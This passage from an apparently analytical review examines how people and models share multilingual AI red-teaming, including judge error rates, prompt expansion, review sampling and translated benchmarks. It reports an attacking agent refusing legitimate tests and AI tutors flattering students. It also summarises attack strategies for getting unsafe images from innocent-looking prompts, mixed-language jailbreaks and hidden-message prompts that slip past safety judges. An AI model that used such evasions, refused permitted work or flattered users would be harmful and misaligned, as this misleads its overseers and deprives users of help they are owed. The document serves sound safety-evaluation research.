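But IndicSafe's kappa of 0.64 does not guarantee good sensitivity. In the Japanese results, the judge had a kappa of 0.62 on one model and still missed half of the harmful replies. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, because IndicSafe had four labels. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also checked 400 cases for errors and found 33 unsafe replies the judge had called safe and 15 harmless ones it had called unsafe. If the judge flagged about 19% of these cases, as it did overall, its sensitivity was roughly 65% and its specificity 95%. The true unsafe rate would then be about 23%.

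These errors also affect the study's main finding. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages, and conclude that safety varies greatly with language. Some of that variation must come from the judge, which made 48 errors in 400 cases and so was right about 88% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would label all 12 translations correctly for only $0.88^{12}$, or 22%, of prompts, even if the model behaved identically in every language. The judge probably repeats some mistakes across translations, which would make this effect smaller, but the 12.8% figure still exaggerates how much the models' behaviour changed.

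The human sample has 250 replies per language, which is only 25 for each model. Grok-3 gave unsafe replies about 1% of the time, so its 25 replies in Nepali probably included no unsafe ones. The sample is large enough to estimate roughly how well the judge does in Nepali, but not how well it does on Grok-3's replies in Nepali.

Mondal and colleagues' judge made the opposite error. Native speakers scored 100 replies in each of four languages on the judge's five-point scale.

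| Language | Attack success rate according to people | According to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 80% | 88% |
| Hindi | 49% | 54% |
| Marathi | 71% | 78% |
| Punjabi | 68% | 72% |

The judge's rate was four to eight points too high in every language. Yet its agreement with people on whether replies were safe or unsafe was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. (A table in the appendix gives 0.89 for Bengali and a perfect 1.00 for Punjabi.)

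The two results are compatible because they use different thresholds. Mondal and colleagues counted replies rated 3 or above as unsafe for the agreement score, but only those rated 4 or 5 for the attack success rate. The Punjabi figures suggest that the judge and the annotators rated exactly the same replies unsafe but disagreed about how bad some of them were. A developer who reports the share of replies rated 4 or 5 needs to measure agreement at that threshold.

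### Why good agreement may not carry over

A judge that does well on one dataset can do badly on another because harmful replies are rarer there. On average, people in Mondal and colleagues' check counted 67% of replies as successful attacks, and the judge counted 73%. A judge that flagged 97% of harmful replies and 24% of harmless ones would produce about this result, and it would be right 90% of the time. If only 5% of a safer model's replies were harmful, the same judge would flag 28%.

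A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the material. It may recognise instructions for making a weapon but miss an insult that depends on caste. Fiedler shows such a change using exam questions with known answers. Two judges marked biology answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The first judge's $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the second's was 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler applied the same corrections to both models, a comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. In maths, the judges were more consistent and the corrections worked better. The experiment did not involve safety or different languages, but a judge's error rates could shift similarly between English and Khmer.

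Many researchers who use model judges in multilingual settings don't check whether the judgments are accurate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention model judges in the main archive of research on language processing. Only 33 of them used the judges to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of those 33, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight made no check. Four of the 33 dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those four made no check.

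Even the 23 papers often checked their judges in the wrong languages. One built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight, one justified its judge of Nepali by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities, and another treated its judge's preferences in 18 languages as correct by definition. Researchers may skip these checks because annotators are hard to find, but the shortage of data that makes annotators necessary also weakens the judge.

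Adding a second model as a judge is easier than adding people, and 15 of the 33 papers relied on a single family of models. But different models can make the same mistakes. In BabelSafe, at least four of five models agreed on each response label, yet individual people disagreed with more than a quarter of those labels. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a person should check the response, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

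The review also cites a study of judges in 25 languages, in which neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably made verdicts more consistent. That study and the judges in IndicSafe and IndicSafeEval are now dated. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes, especially obvious ones such as missing a password in plain sight. A developer who switches to a newer judge still has to measure its error rates again, but can use the old human labels to do so.

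### Pictures, voices and video

All these checks used text, and even tests of multimodal models often end with a written reply. In Lingua-SafetyBench, for example, models received pictures but answered in text, and the judge agreed with people about 93% of the time. Judging a generated picture, voice or video is a different task, and there is much less evidence on how well models do it.

A model that judged Microsoft's office pictures one at a time could reasonably pass every one and miss the stereotype. To detect it, the developer would have to use the model to record the apparent gender in each picture and then look at the totals.

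Checking a model judge against human labels can also miss harm in images. In Adversarial Nibbler, at least one rater saw a stereotype or bias in 150 images, but a majority of raters confirmed it in only three. If a developer treated the majority vote as correct, a judge that passed the other 147 would appear to have made no mistakes on them.

A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, accent and voice, so a judge given only transcripts could not have detected GPT-4o imitating its user's voice. Transcription errors also add to the judge's own. If transcription preserves the harmful meaning of 80% of harmful replies, and the judge catches 90% of those, only 72% of harmful replies are caught. Speech recognition tends to be worse in low-resource languages, so a model could appear safer in Khmer than in English just because more of its harmful replies were lost in transcription. A judge that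 processes audio directly avoids transcription, but developers would still have to test whether it can interpret Khmer speech.

Many models process a video as a series of still frames, so a model judging harm may miss a brief scene. If it samples eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute clip, the frames are 7.5 seconds apart, and a two-second scene will fall between them about 73% of the time. Sampling more frames reduces this risk but requires more computation. Frames also leave out the soundtrack, which may give a harmless picture a harmful meaning.

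Checking the judge also takes longer in these media. Three raters would need a total of 15 hours to label 200 one-minute clips, compared with five hours for 200 written replies. The developer can't assume that a check on written Khmer covers spoken Khmer, since the judge may work much better in one than in the other.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* lets a developer use an imperfect judge without relying on it. People label a random sample of replies, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimated failure rate is

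$$\hat{r} = h + \lambda\,(m_{\text{large}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

where $h$ is the share of the sample that people call harmful, and the two values of $m$ are the shares that the judge flags in the large set and in the sample. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how closely the judge's labels follow people's, and the method chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose people find 10 harmful replies in a sample of 200, or 5%. The judge flags 14% of the same sample and 16% of another 10,000 replies. The judge's false alarms inflate both figures, so they largely cancel out in the difference. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer harmful replies than usual. With $\lambda$ at about 0.3, the estimate rises from 5% to 5.6%.

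If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to around zero and the developer just gets the human estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't fall back on the human estimate in this way, and in Fiedler's simulations it became much less reliable than prediction-powered inference as the judge got worse.

The amount of work the method saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human and machine labels. When machine labels are plentiful, $n$ human labels give about the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels would without the judge. The table shows this for 200 human labels.

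| Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 270 |
| 70% | 95% | 5% | 270 |
| 90% | 99% | 5% | 740 |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 540 |

For a fairly safe model, a judge that is right 90% of the time replaces only about 70 labels, or less than two hours of work for three raters. Raising its specificity to 99% would save more than 13 hours. A developer choosing a judge for a safe model should therefore usually prefer one with fewer false alarms, even if it misses somewhat more harm. The method saves more when failures are common, as they are in attacks on weak models.

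The savings don't carry over from one model to the next. Fiedler points out that the method needs human labels on replies from the model being tested, so a developer comparing four models in Khmer needs four labeled samples. The labels also have to match what the developer wants to estimate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people rate individual documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. Red-teamers would face a similar mismatch if they estimated success rates per goal, because raters judge one attempt at a time.

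Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge only towards the human raters' decisions, so the estimate will leave out any stereotype they overlooked. The method also needs some harmful replies in the human-rated sample. When the true failure rate is 1%, a random sample of 200 replies contains no harmful ones about 13% of the time, and the developer then learns nothing about what the judge misses.

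## How can people and models share the work?

Teams can divide red-teaming between people and models by having people check a sample of a model judge's verdicts. They can also divide the writing of attacks. The table compares four *hybrid protocols*, or fixed divisions of the work, with a test done entirely by people. It gives the human hours needed for 1,000 attacks on one model, again assuming that an attack takes 15 minutes to write and that three people spend 30 seconds each on the reply. The other assumptions are 28 variants per seed prompt, five minutes to steer and edit a machine-written attack, and human checks on a fifth of a model judge's verdicts.

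| Division of work | Cost that falls | Human hours | What the team can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write and judge everything | None | 275 | Harms the testers don't know |
| People write seeds, models expand them, people judge | Writing | 34 | Harms unlike any in the seeds |
| Models attack, people review | Writing | 25 | Harms the attacking model never tries |
| People write, models judge, people check some verdicts | Judging | 255 | Mistakes that all the judges share |
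| People steer an automated attacker and judge | Part of the writing | 108 | Harms outside the steering person's knowledge |

When a team tests one model, it saves far more time by handing over the writing than the judging. If it hands over most of both, writing 36 seeds and checking a fifth of the verdicts itself, it needs only 14 hours but has the blind spots of both arrangements.

A model used to write attacks may leave out some harms because of its own safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one agent, which runs attacks for a human operator, sometimes refused legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. Models with strong safeguards refused to write attacks on subjects such as self-harm. One study avoided this by using a different model as both attacker and judge, but any harm that this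 model does not detect can be missed in both the attacks and the judging.

People who review attacks can also guide the next round. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a system that proposes borderline inputs for an AI application and shows the developer how the application responds. The developer marks the wrong answers and gives a short reason, the system generates similar cases, and every labelled case joins a growing test set. In a controlled study with 16 people, participants built larger and richer test sets with the system than with a baseline. But they were applying their own policies, so they didn't have to work out what somebody else would find harmful.

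### From 1,000 prompts to 138,000 images

Seed2Harvest, which Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues describe in *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), is a well-documented example of expanding seeds. It starts from Adversarial Nibbler, the competition to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Over four rounds, the competition collected 3,748 different prompts and participants' notes on how the prompts worked. The team sorted these notes into seven strategies: coded language, double meanings, vague wording, negation (which image generators often ignore), harmless objects that look like harmful ones, changes of demographic group, and changes of place.

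Sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones by eight to one, so the team chose 250 seeds from each of four categories (bias, hate, sex and violence), drawing on as many participants as possible. Four language models then each wrote five variants of every seed for each of the seven strategies. From each batch of 20, software kept the four that differed most in meaning, leaving 28 variants per seed. The models refused some of the most sensitive requests, so the final set had 27,650 prompts instead of 28,000. Five image generators each produced one picture per prompt, for a total of more than 138,000.

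Collecting the seeds took months. Once the team had set up the process, expanding them took about 12 hours of computing. Writing 27,650 prompts by hand at 15 minutes each would take about 6,900 hours. But variants of one seed tend to give similar results, and if those results had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would give only about as much information as 1,900 independent prompts.

Three automatic classifiers scored the pictures. The table shows the share that each one flagged as unsafe.

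| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the seeds) | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Models given seeds but no strategies | 40% | 3% | 17% |
| Models given strategies but no seeds | 51% | 2% | 12% |
| Seed2Harvest (seeds and strategies) | 31% | 36% | 12% |

Quaye and colleagues call Seed2Harvest's success rates comparable to those of the human prompts. The averages across the three classifiers are close (26% against 25%), but the rates on each individual classifier are not. Seed2Harvest had the highest rate on the Stable Diffusion filter and the lowest on the other two.

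The comparison is also unfair to Seed2Harvest. The figures for people cover only images that participants submitted to the competition, which they had picked as harmful from sets of up to a dozen. Seed2Harvest's figures cover every image its prompts produced, so the expanded prompts may be more effective than they appear in the table.

A bigger problem is that NudeNet checks only for nudity, and the Stable Diffusion filter compares each picture with 17 concepts, all of them sexual. Yet that filter flagged 41% of the pictures from bias seeds and 40% of those from sexual seeds. The variants may have turned prompts about stereotypes into prompts that produce nudity, or the filter may have raised many false alarms. The classifier scores don't show which explanation is right. Q16, which covers a wider range of harms, flagged only 6% of the pictures from bias seeds.

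In the original competition, Quaye and colleagues had already compared a set of proprietary image classifiers with human raters. The classifiers caught more than 99% of the unsafe images that raters had labelled as sexual and 59% of those labelled as violent, but only four of 17 labelled as bias and three of ten labelled as hate. The Stable Diffusion filter caught 40% of the images that people considered unsafe. Automatic scoring is therefore weakest on stereotypes and hate, where the human seeds should add most.

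Having people judge every image would cancel out the savings. In the competition, five raters judged each image, and each took about five minutes on average because they also answered questions about the prompt and the harm. At that rate, 138,000 images would take 57,500 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would take about 417 hours, or 25 hours if three raters each spent 30 seconds per image and gave only a verdict.

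### More places, but more kinds of failure?

The expanded prompts mention 535 different places, compared with 58 in the seeds, but the expanded set is also 28 times as large. Quaye and colleagues present the increase as much broader coverage. Models given seeds but no strategies produced a set about the size of the original that mentions 186 places.

The team also reports Shannon entropy, which accounts for how evenly the prompts are spread across places. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equally common places. Entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, or from about 39 equally common places to about 179. By this measure, variety grew less than fivefold while the number of prompts grew 28-fold. One of the seven strategies was to change the place, so the count partly reflects how well the models followed instructions.

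Even if the variants do cover more places, they may not reveal more kinds of failure. If an image generator draws every African city as a dusty village, prompts about 40 cities will reveal the same failure 40 times. The pictures might also contain 40 different errors, about clothing, buildings or religion, but finding them would take people who know the cities. To test whether the variants widen coverage, a team could take equal-sized samples of pictures from the seeds and from the variants, have such people sort them by kind of failure without knowing which were which, and count the kinds in each sample. The team could also use those counts to estimate how many kinds remained undiscovered.

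*Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) extended the evaluation to two other prompt collections, I2P and CoPro. Across all three collections, the expanded prompts were about as effective as the human baselines, and geographic and demographic coverage rose about 20-fold on average, so the method isn't specific to the competition's prompts. But coverage here still refers to places and groups, and the result doesn't show whether the prompts exposed new kinds of failure.

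The preprint used DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion as its image generators, to match the competition. These date from 2022 and 2023, so the success rates are weak evidence about current generators. The seeds can also go out of date, because a generator that handles negation correctly will resist one of the seven strategies and may have new weaknesses that nobody could have seen in 2023.

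Expansion also reproduces gaps in the seeds, as Quaye and colleagues acknowledge. In the competition's first round, one participant supplied about 37% of the submissions. Choosing seeds from many participants reduces this imbalance. Nobody in Africa wrote a prompt in that round, so the organisers ran a recruitment campaign in sub-Saharan Africa. A language model can add "Nairobi" to an American participant's prompt, but the result may be an American stereotype of Nairobi.

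### Steering an attacker with a persona

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people steer an automated attacker by describing a persona, an imagined person whose background and motives shape the attacks. In a first test without people, GPT-4o rewrote up to 150 seed prompts, attacked six models and judged the replies. An existing method, which varies the type of harm and style of attack, succeeded on 15.3% of attempts. Adding machine-written personas of expert red-teamers raised this to 22.3%. Personas of ordinary users raised it only to 16.0%, but produced the prompts with the most varied wording.

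Eleven practitioners then wrote their own personas and edited the resulting prompts. Those who made more edits succeeded in more attacks (a correlation of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas succeeded in fewer. Deng and colleagues conclude that people should spend their time refining prompts instead of inventing personas.

That is plausible, but people who make more edits also have more chances to succeed, so the correlation may partly reflect persistence. The paper also counts no successes for one participant but elsewhere describes a successful attack by the same person, and with 11 participants, one miscount could matter. Everyone worked by hand first and with personas last, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice.

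Some participants found it easier to explore harmful subjects through a fictional character than in the first person, which could make the work less distressing. But one noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not members of it. Someone from the group can correct this by editing the prompts, but an outsider may not notice the problem.

### Which replies should people read?

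When models judge most of the replies, a team has to decide which ones people will check. It can choose at random, pick replies the judges disagree on, or start with those that could do the most harm.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used models to label 37,660 replies to Chinese prompts and had people check a random sample, weighted towards replies on which the models disagreed. Three models judged each reply as safe, unsafe or disputed. People checked a random 20% of the replies on which all three agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split, and 80% of those with three different verdicts. A fourth model also reviewed every split. Three human experts gave their verdicts independently before discussing them, and the final human label replaced the models' labels.

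Made-up counts for 10,000 replies show how to interpret the results of such a design.

| Judges' verdicts | Replies | Checked by people | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 9,000 | 1,800 | 36 | 180 |
| Two to one | 900 | 360 | 90 | 225 |
| All differ | 100 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,240 | 166 | 455 |

People found wrong labels on 7.4% of the replies they read, but the estimated share for the whole set is 4.6%, because they read a larger share of the difficult cases. To estimate the total errors in each row, the team has to divide the errors found by the share of that row that people read. Checking corrects only the labels that people see, so about 289 wrong labels would remain, half of them on replies where all three judges agreed.

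A team that checked only disagreements would never find the errors in the first row. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors that tell students what they want to hear, researchers read all 530 cases on which two model judges disagreed and 100 random cases on which they agreed. In ten of the 100 cases of agreement, both judges had passed a reply that people considered sycophantic.

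The disagreements were less informative. People called 520 of the 530 replies sycophantic, so counting a reply as a failure whenever either judge flagged it would have been right for 98% of them. Reading all 530 disagreements changed only ten of the verdicts that rule would have given, the same number as reading 100 agreements. The researchers could not have known this in advance, which is another reason to check some of both.

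Agreement between judges can be especially misleading when they all miss the same attack. Yang and colleagues also tested seven specialised safety judges on prompts that hide a message in the first characters of successive lines. The judges caught 1% to 14% of the unsafe replies in one version of the attack and 1% to 26% in another, so they would usually have agreed that an unsafe reply was safe. A team that takes a separate random sample for each type of attack is more likely to notice such a failure.

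Choosing which replies people review by severity makes sense when the aim is to prevent harm, since a reply that helps someone build a weapon matters more than a rude one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers' priorities should also depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether anyone can do something about it, and what the check costs. But a model usually has to estimate severity before anyone reads the reply, so if it doesn't recognise a Khmer insult, it will put that reply at the bottom of the list.

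A team with time to check 200 of 2,000 Khmer replies might choose 100 at random, 60 on which judges disagree, and 40 that look most dangerous. If five of the random 100 were harmful, the estimated failure rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The team could use the machine labels to narrow that margin. It should use the other 100 replies to find failures, but not to calculate a simple failure rate.

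### What happens inside red teams

Protocols like these assume that people have time to do their part and that somebody acts on the results. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work and found that neither was guaranteed.

Eleven interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to turn scarce examples of convincing misinformation into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method. These opinions are weak evidence about automated attackers such as GPT-Red, because the tools the interviewees distrusted are now old, and the interviewees were mostly young and more than half had less than a year's experience.

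The organisational problems are less likely to have disappeared. Eleven interviewees said testing began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding could require expensive changes. One tester recalled a boss hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. In another project, leaders ordered the team to stop after it found a flaw the defenders couldn't fix.

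Some teams tested only what regulators would check. One expert described working from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and writing prompts to see whether a model would repeat them. People and models sharing the work from such a list could test every term thousands of times and still miss any harm the list left out.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

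### How much should a team automate?

These accounts support automation in some ways. A model can read violent or sexual material without distress. Automated tests are cheap enough to run throughout development, when changes are easier to make, instead of once before release. Model judges also cost far less than people. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses an illustrative price of $5 for a human judgement, compared with a cent or less for a model's.

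In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) accept that automation can save money, protect people and increase scale. They argue that it should also preserve testers' skills, their control over the work and their ability to adapt to new risks. They base their warning on content moderation, which social media companies largely automated to process more posts at lower cost. Moderators then had to keep up with faster systems without more support, and false alarms could add to their workload.

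The comparison with moderation is imperfect because social media companies can't control how much their users post, whereas a red team decides how many attacks to generate and can stop when its reviewers are busy. Zhang, Suh and colleagues also offer no measurements showing that red-teamers lose skills when software writes the attacks. But the concern is reasonable, because someone has to come up with seed prompts and new strategies. If the only three Khmer-speaking testers spend two years labelling machine-written attacks, they will get little practice at inventing their own.

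Some proposals in *Effective Automation* would reduce testers' distress without replacing the testers. Software could turn realistic images into drawings before testers see them, and new testers could start with milder material. Models could also write variants of experts' prompts, as in Seed2Harvest.

A team can automate nearly everything except choosing the goals and inspecting a sample of the successes when a program can check for the harm. For stereotypes and insults in a language with few testers, the team should automate the repetitive work but reserve some of the testers' time for open-ended attacks. In the earlier Khmer example, reserving ten of the 50 hours would reduce the machine-written attacks that the speakers could review from 2,000 to 1,600, but give them time to write and judge about 36 of their own. At Seed2Harvest's expansion rate, those 36 attacks would produce about 1,000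 new variants for the next round.

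## Do hybrid protocols carry over to new languages?

A developer with a working hybrid protocol in English already has a list of harms, thousands of attacks, software that varies and sends them, a model judge and a procedure for settling disputes. If the developer adds Khmer, each part it can reuse saves time for the few Khmer speakers it can find. The table shows roughly what carries over.

| Stage | Reuse from English | Rebuild locally | Tested across languages? |
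|---|---|---|---|
| Defining harms | Broad categories, such as weapons or self-harm | Local taboos, laws and targets of abuse | Yes, mainly on safety filters |
| Writing seeds | Requests that mean the same everywhere | Slang, mixed languages and local harms | Partly, with few fair comparisons |
| Expanding seeds | Software and attack strategies | Checks that variants sound natural and are still harmful | Hardly at all |
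| Translating | Machine translation as a first draft | Corrections by speakers | Yes |
| Judging | The model and its English instructions | A human-labelled sample | Yes, but least in low-resource languages |
| Settling disputes | The procedure | The people and their decisions | Hardly at all |

Most of the evidence comes from studies of single stages of a protocol. No published study appears to have moved a whole protocol to a new language and counted how many kinds of failure it still found.

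### Local harms are hard to recognise in English too

Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models as safety filters, which flag harmful prompts or replies, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One set of prompts was translated from English benchmarks. Native speakers wrote a second set of clearly safe or clearly harmful prompts about local topics. A third set consisted of requests for content that promoted things people in a given country should not do.

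The filters scored five to six points lower (out of 100) in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on all three sets. They scored about 36 points lower on prompts about local taboos than on general prompts, and this gap was the same in English as in the other languages. A filter that lacks information about a Thai taboo misses it in both English and Thai, so translating more English prompts into Thai would not reveal the problem.

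The 36-point drop may overstate the effect. This kind of score tends to fall when a smaller share of the prompts is harmful, and many prompts in the third set counted as safe because annotators reached no clear majority. Replies without a clear majority counted as harmful, and the score for replies still fell by 21 points.

The filters still did well on the second set, which mentioned local landmarks, festivals and public figures but required little knowledge of local norms. A developer who swaps Thai names into English prompts will therefore learn little about Thai taboos. Changing the place in a prompt, as Seed2Harvest does, may have the same weakness.

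Some teams design their tests around each country instead. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 specific types of harm for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. *AfriGuard* (2026) uses country-specific scenarios in ten African languages and English, and pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones so that testers can also see whether a model refuses safe requests. A developer could keep its English categories for comparison and add a local list.

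### What do translated prompts miss?

Translating prompts is much cheaper than having native speakers write new ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the paper behind the XSafety benchmark, reports a cost of $3,000 for professionals to proofread machine translations twice. With 2,800 prompts in each of nine languages, that is about 12 cents per translation. A prompt that takes a native speaker 15 minutes to write at $18 an hour costs $4.50, nearly 40 times as much.

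Translation quality varies widely. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 97% agreement when people checked 100 machine-translated prompts per language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had reviewers check 720 translations into South Asian languages and replaced only 28. But the LinguaSafe benchmark began with error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, which fell to 12% and 3% after a model rewrote the translations and people corrected them. The studies used different prompts and probably different definitions of an error, so a team can't assume that any of these results will hold for its own material.

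The LinguaSafe figures appear in the broadest review of such tests, Mustafa and Wu's (2026) *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, which examined 37 benchmarks, including 27 on safety. (The Majority World means the regions where most people live, such as Africa, South Asia and Latin America.) Native speakers produced all the material for only eight of the 37, while 25 mixed native, translated or machine-written text. Of the safety benchmarks, 18 did not meaningfully account for dialects or mixed languages, and only seven focused on low-resource languages.

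Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.44 for dialects and mixed languages, and 0.81 for local categories of harm. These scores are rough. When the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, only 51% of the scores matched exactly. Weighted kappa was 0.71 for local harms but 0.21 for both dialect coverage and native data, so the local harm average is more trustworthy than the dialect one. They then sharpened the definitions and rescored, but did not measure agreement again.

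The review gives several examples of what translation can lose:

- Some models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.
- Attacks that mixed languages within a sentence succeeded 46.7% more often than attacks in English alone, and success rose with the number of languages. Few people mix more than two or three in one sentence, so this may overstate the risk from ordinary speech.
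- ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate unsafe text or changed its meaning, which would make a translated test milder than the original.

Coverage depends on users' age as well as their language. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a paper on a Kazakh dataset, notes that many standard benchmarks use adult phrasing and miss teenagers' everyday situations.

Mustafa and Wu conclude that native-written benchmarks consistently find weaknesses that translated ones miss. That is plausible, but some of their evidence doesn't separate the effect of local content from the effect of harder attacks. In one comparison, a Chinese benchmark built around local values had an attack success rate of 53% on ChatGPT, while two other Chinese benchmarks had rates of 1.6% and 3.1%. The first benchmark also used more elaborate attacks, which could explain much of the gap.

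Some evidence also favours translation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compared literal translations with culturally adapted versions of the same prompts. The two versions produced similar patterns inside the models, and both were only weakly linked to the patterns associated with safety in English. Literal translations may therefore be enough to reveal a general weakness in a language, though not purely local harms.

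Prompts written by native speakers have gaps too. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. When native speakers' time is limited, a team should translate the prompts it needs for comparison with English and ask the speakers to write about local harms in the slang and mixed language people actually use.

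### From Singlish to Tamil

A good example of a protocol that crosses languages comes from Singapore. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a set of texts for testing safety filters. They started in Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

The 1,341 Singlish texts came from three sources. The team took 553 comments from local web forums and used templates to turn other comments into 495 chatbot requests. One model generated the remaining 293 to get past five existing filters, while another critiqued its attempts. A person removed texts that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

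Even the definitions needed local decisions. The team based its list of protected traits on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Sexuality is not on that list, so abuse about someone's sexuality counted as an insult rather than hate. A team in another country would probably want a different rule.

Local knowledge did not settle every case. Chua and colleagues criticise filters for treating a common Singlish expression of frustration, about jumping onto train tracks, as a serious sign of self-harm. Yet their own instructions for model labellers use a sentence with the same phrase as an example of the milder level of self-harm. The phrase may mean different things in different contexts, so someone has to write down how to treat it.

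Six experts fluent in Singlish first labelled 50 texts for six types of harm. Six models labelled the same texts, and the team chose as labellers the three that agreed best with the experts' consensus, which were Gemini 2.0 Flash (kappa 0.72), o3-mini (0.69) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.68). These three models then labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote.

### What can 50 labelled texts prove?

Chua and colleagues ranked the six models using a method from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). The method leaves out one expert at a time and checks, for each text, whether the model or that expert agrees better with the other experts. Ties count in favour of both. A model's score is the share of texts on which it does at least as well as the left-out expert, averaged across experts.

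The full test also decides whether a model can replace human annotators. Because people cost more, a model can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the person it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, or roughly 100 to 150 items with a stricter allowance of ten points. RabakBench had six experts, twice the minimum, but its 50 texts are at the low end of the recommended range.

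The allowance lets a model pass even if it misses every case of a rare harm. Suppose all six experts identify self-harm in three of 50 texts, and the model misses all three. The experts and the model agree that the other 47 contain no self-harm. The model does worse than each expert on only 6% of the texts, well within the 20-point allowance, so it passes the test for self-harm. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such unbalanced labels.

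A sample of 50 can rule out a bad labeller, but it can't rank good ones or measure their errors precisely. If a model is right on 45 of 50 texts, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. For 50 yes-or-no labels that divide evenly, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference between 0.68 and 0.72 is meaningless. (Six labels per text narrow the margin somewhat.)

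The range is even wider for a single type of harm. In the full set, 76.6% of texts were unsafe. At that rate, the 50 texts would include about 38 unsafe ones, or roughly six for each type of harm if each text had one type. A model that caught five of six could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

A model that passes the test on Singlish text may not pass it on Tamil text or speech. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to projects in which different people label different items, which would help a team with few raters. In its tests of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

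### How the translations fared

Local language professionals chose or wrote Chinese, Malay and Tamil reference translations of 20 Singlish texts over three rounds. They kept nine model translations in Chinese and nine in Tamil, but only two in Malay, where they often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to preserve the tone. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set, using these references as examples, and people rated 200 of its translations in each language from 1 to 5.

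The table compares these ratings with the F1 scores of four filters. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of machine translations | – | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Rating of reference translations | – | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
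| AWS Bedrock | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

WildGuard's score of 2.3 in Tamil means it caught only about 1% of the texts labeled unsafe. But the team copied those labels from the Singlish originals to the translations. If an insult was lost in translation, a filter that correctly passed the Tamil text would still be counted as missing it. Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they may have been strict, but they also rated the machine translations well below the reference ones.

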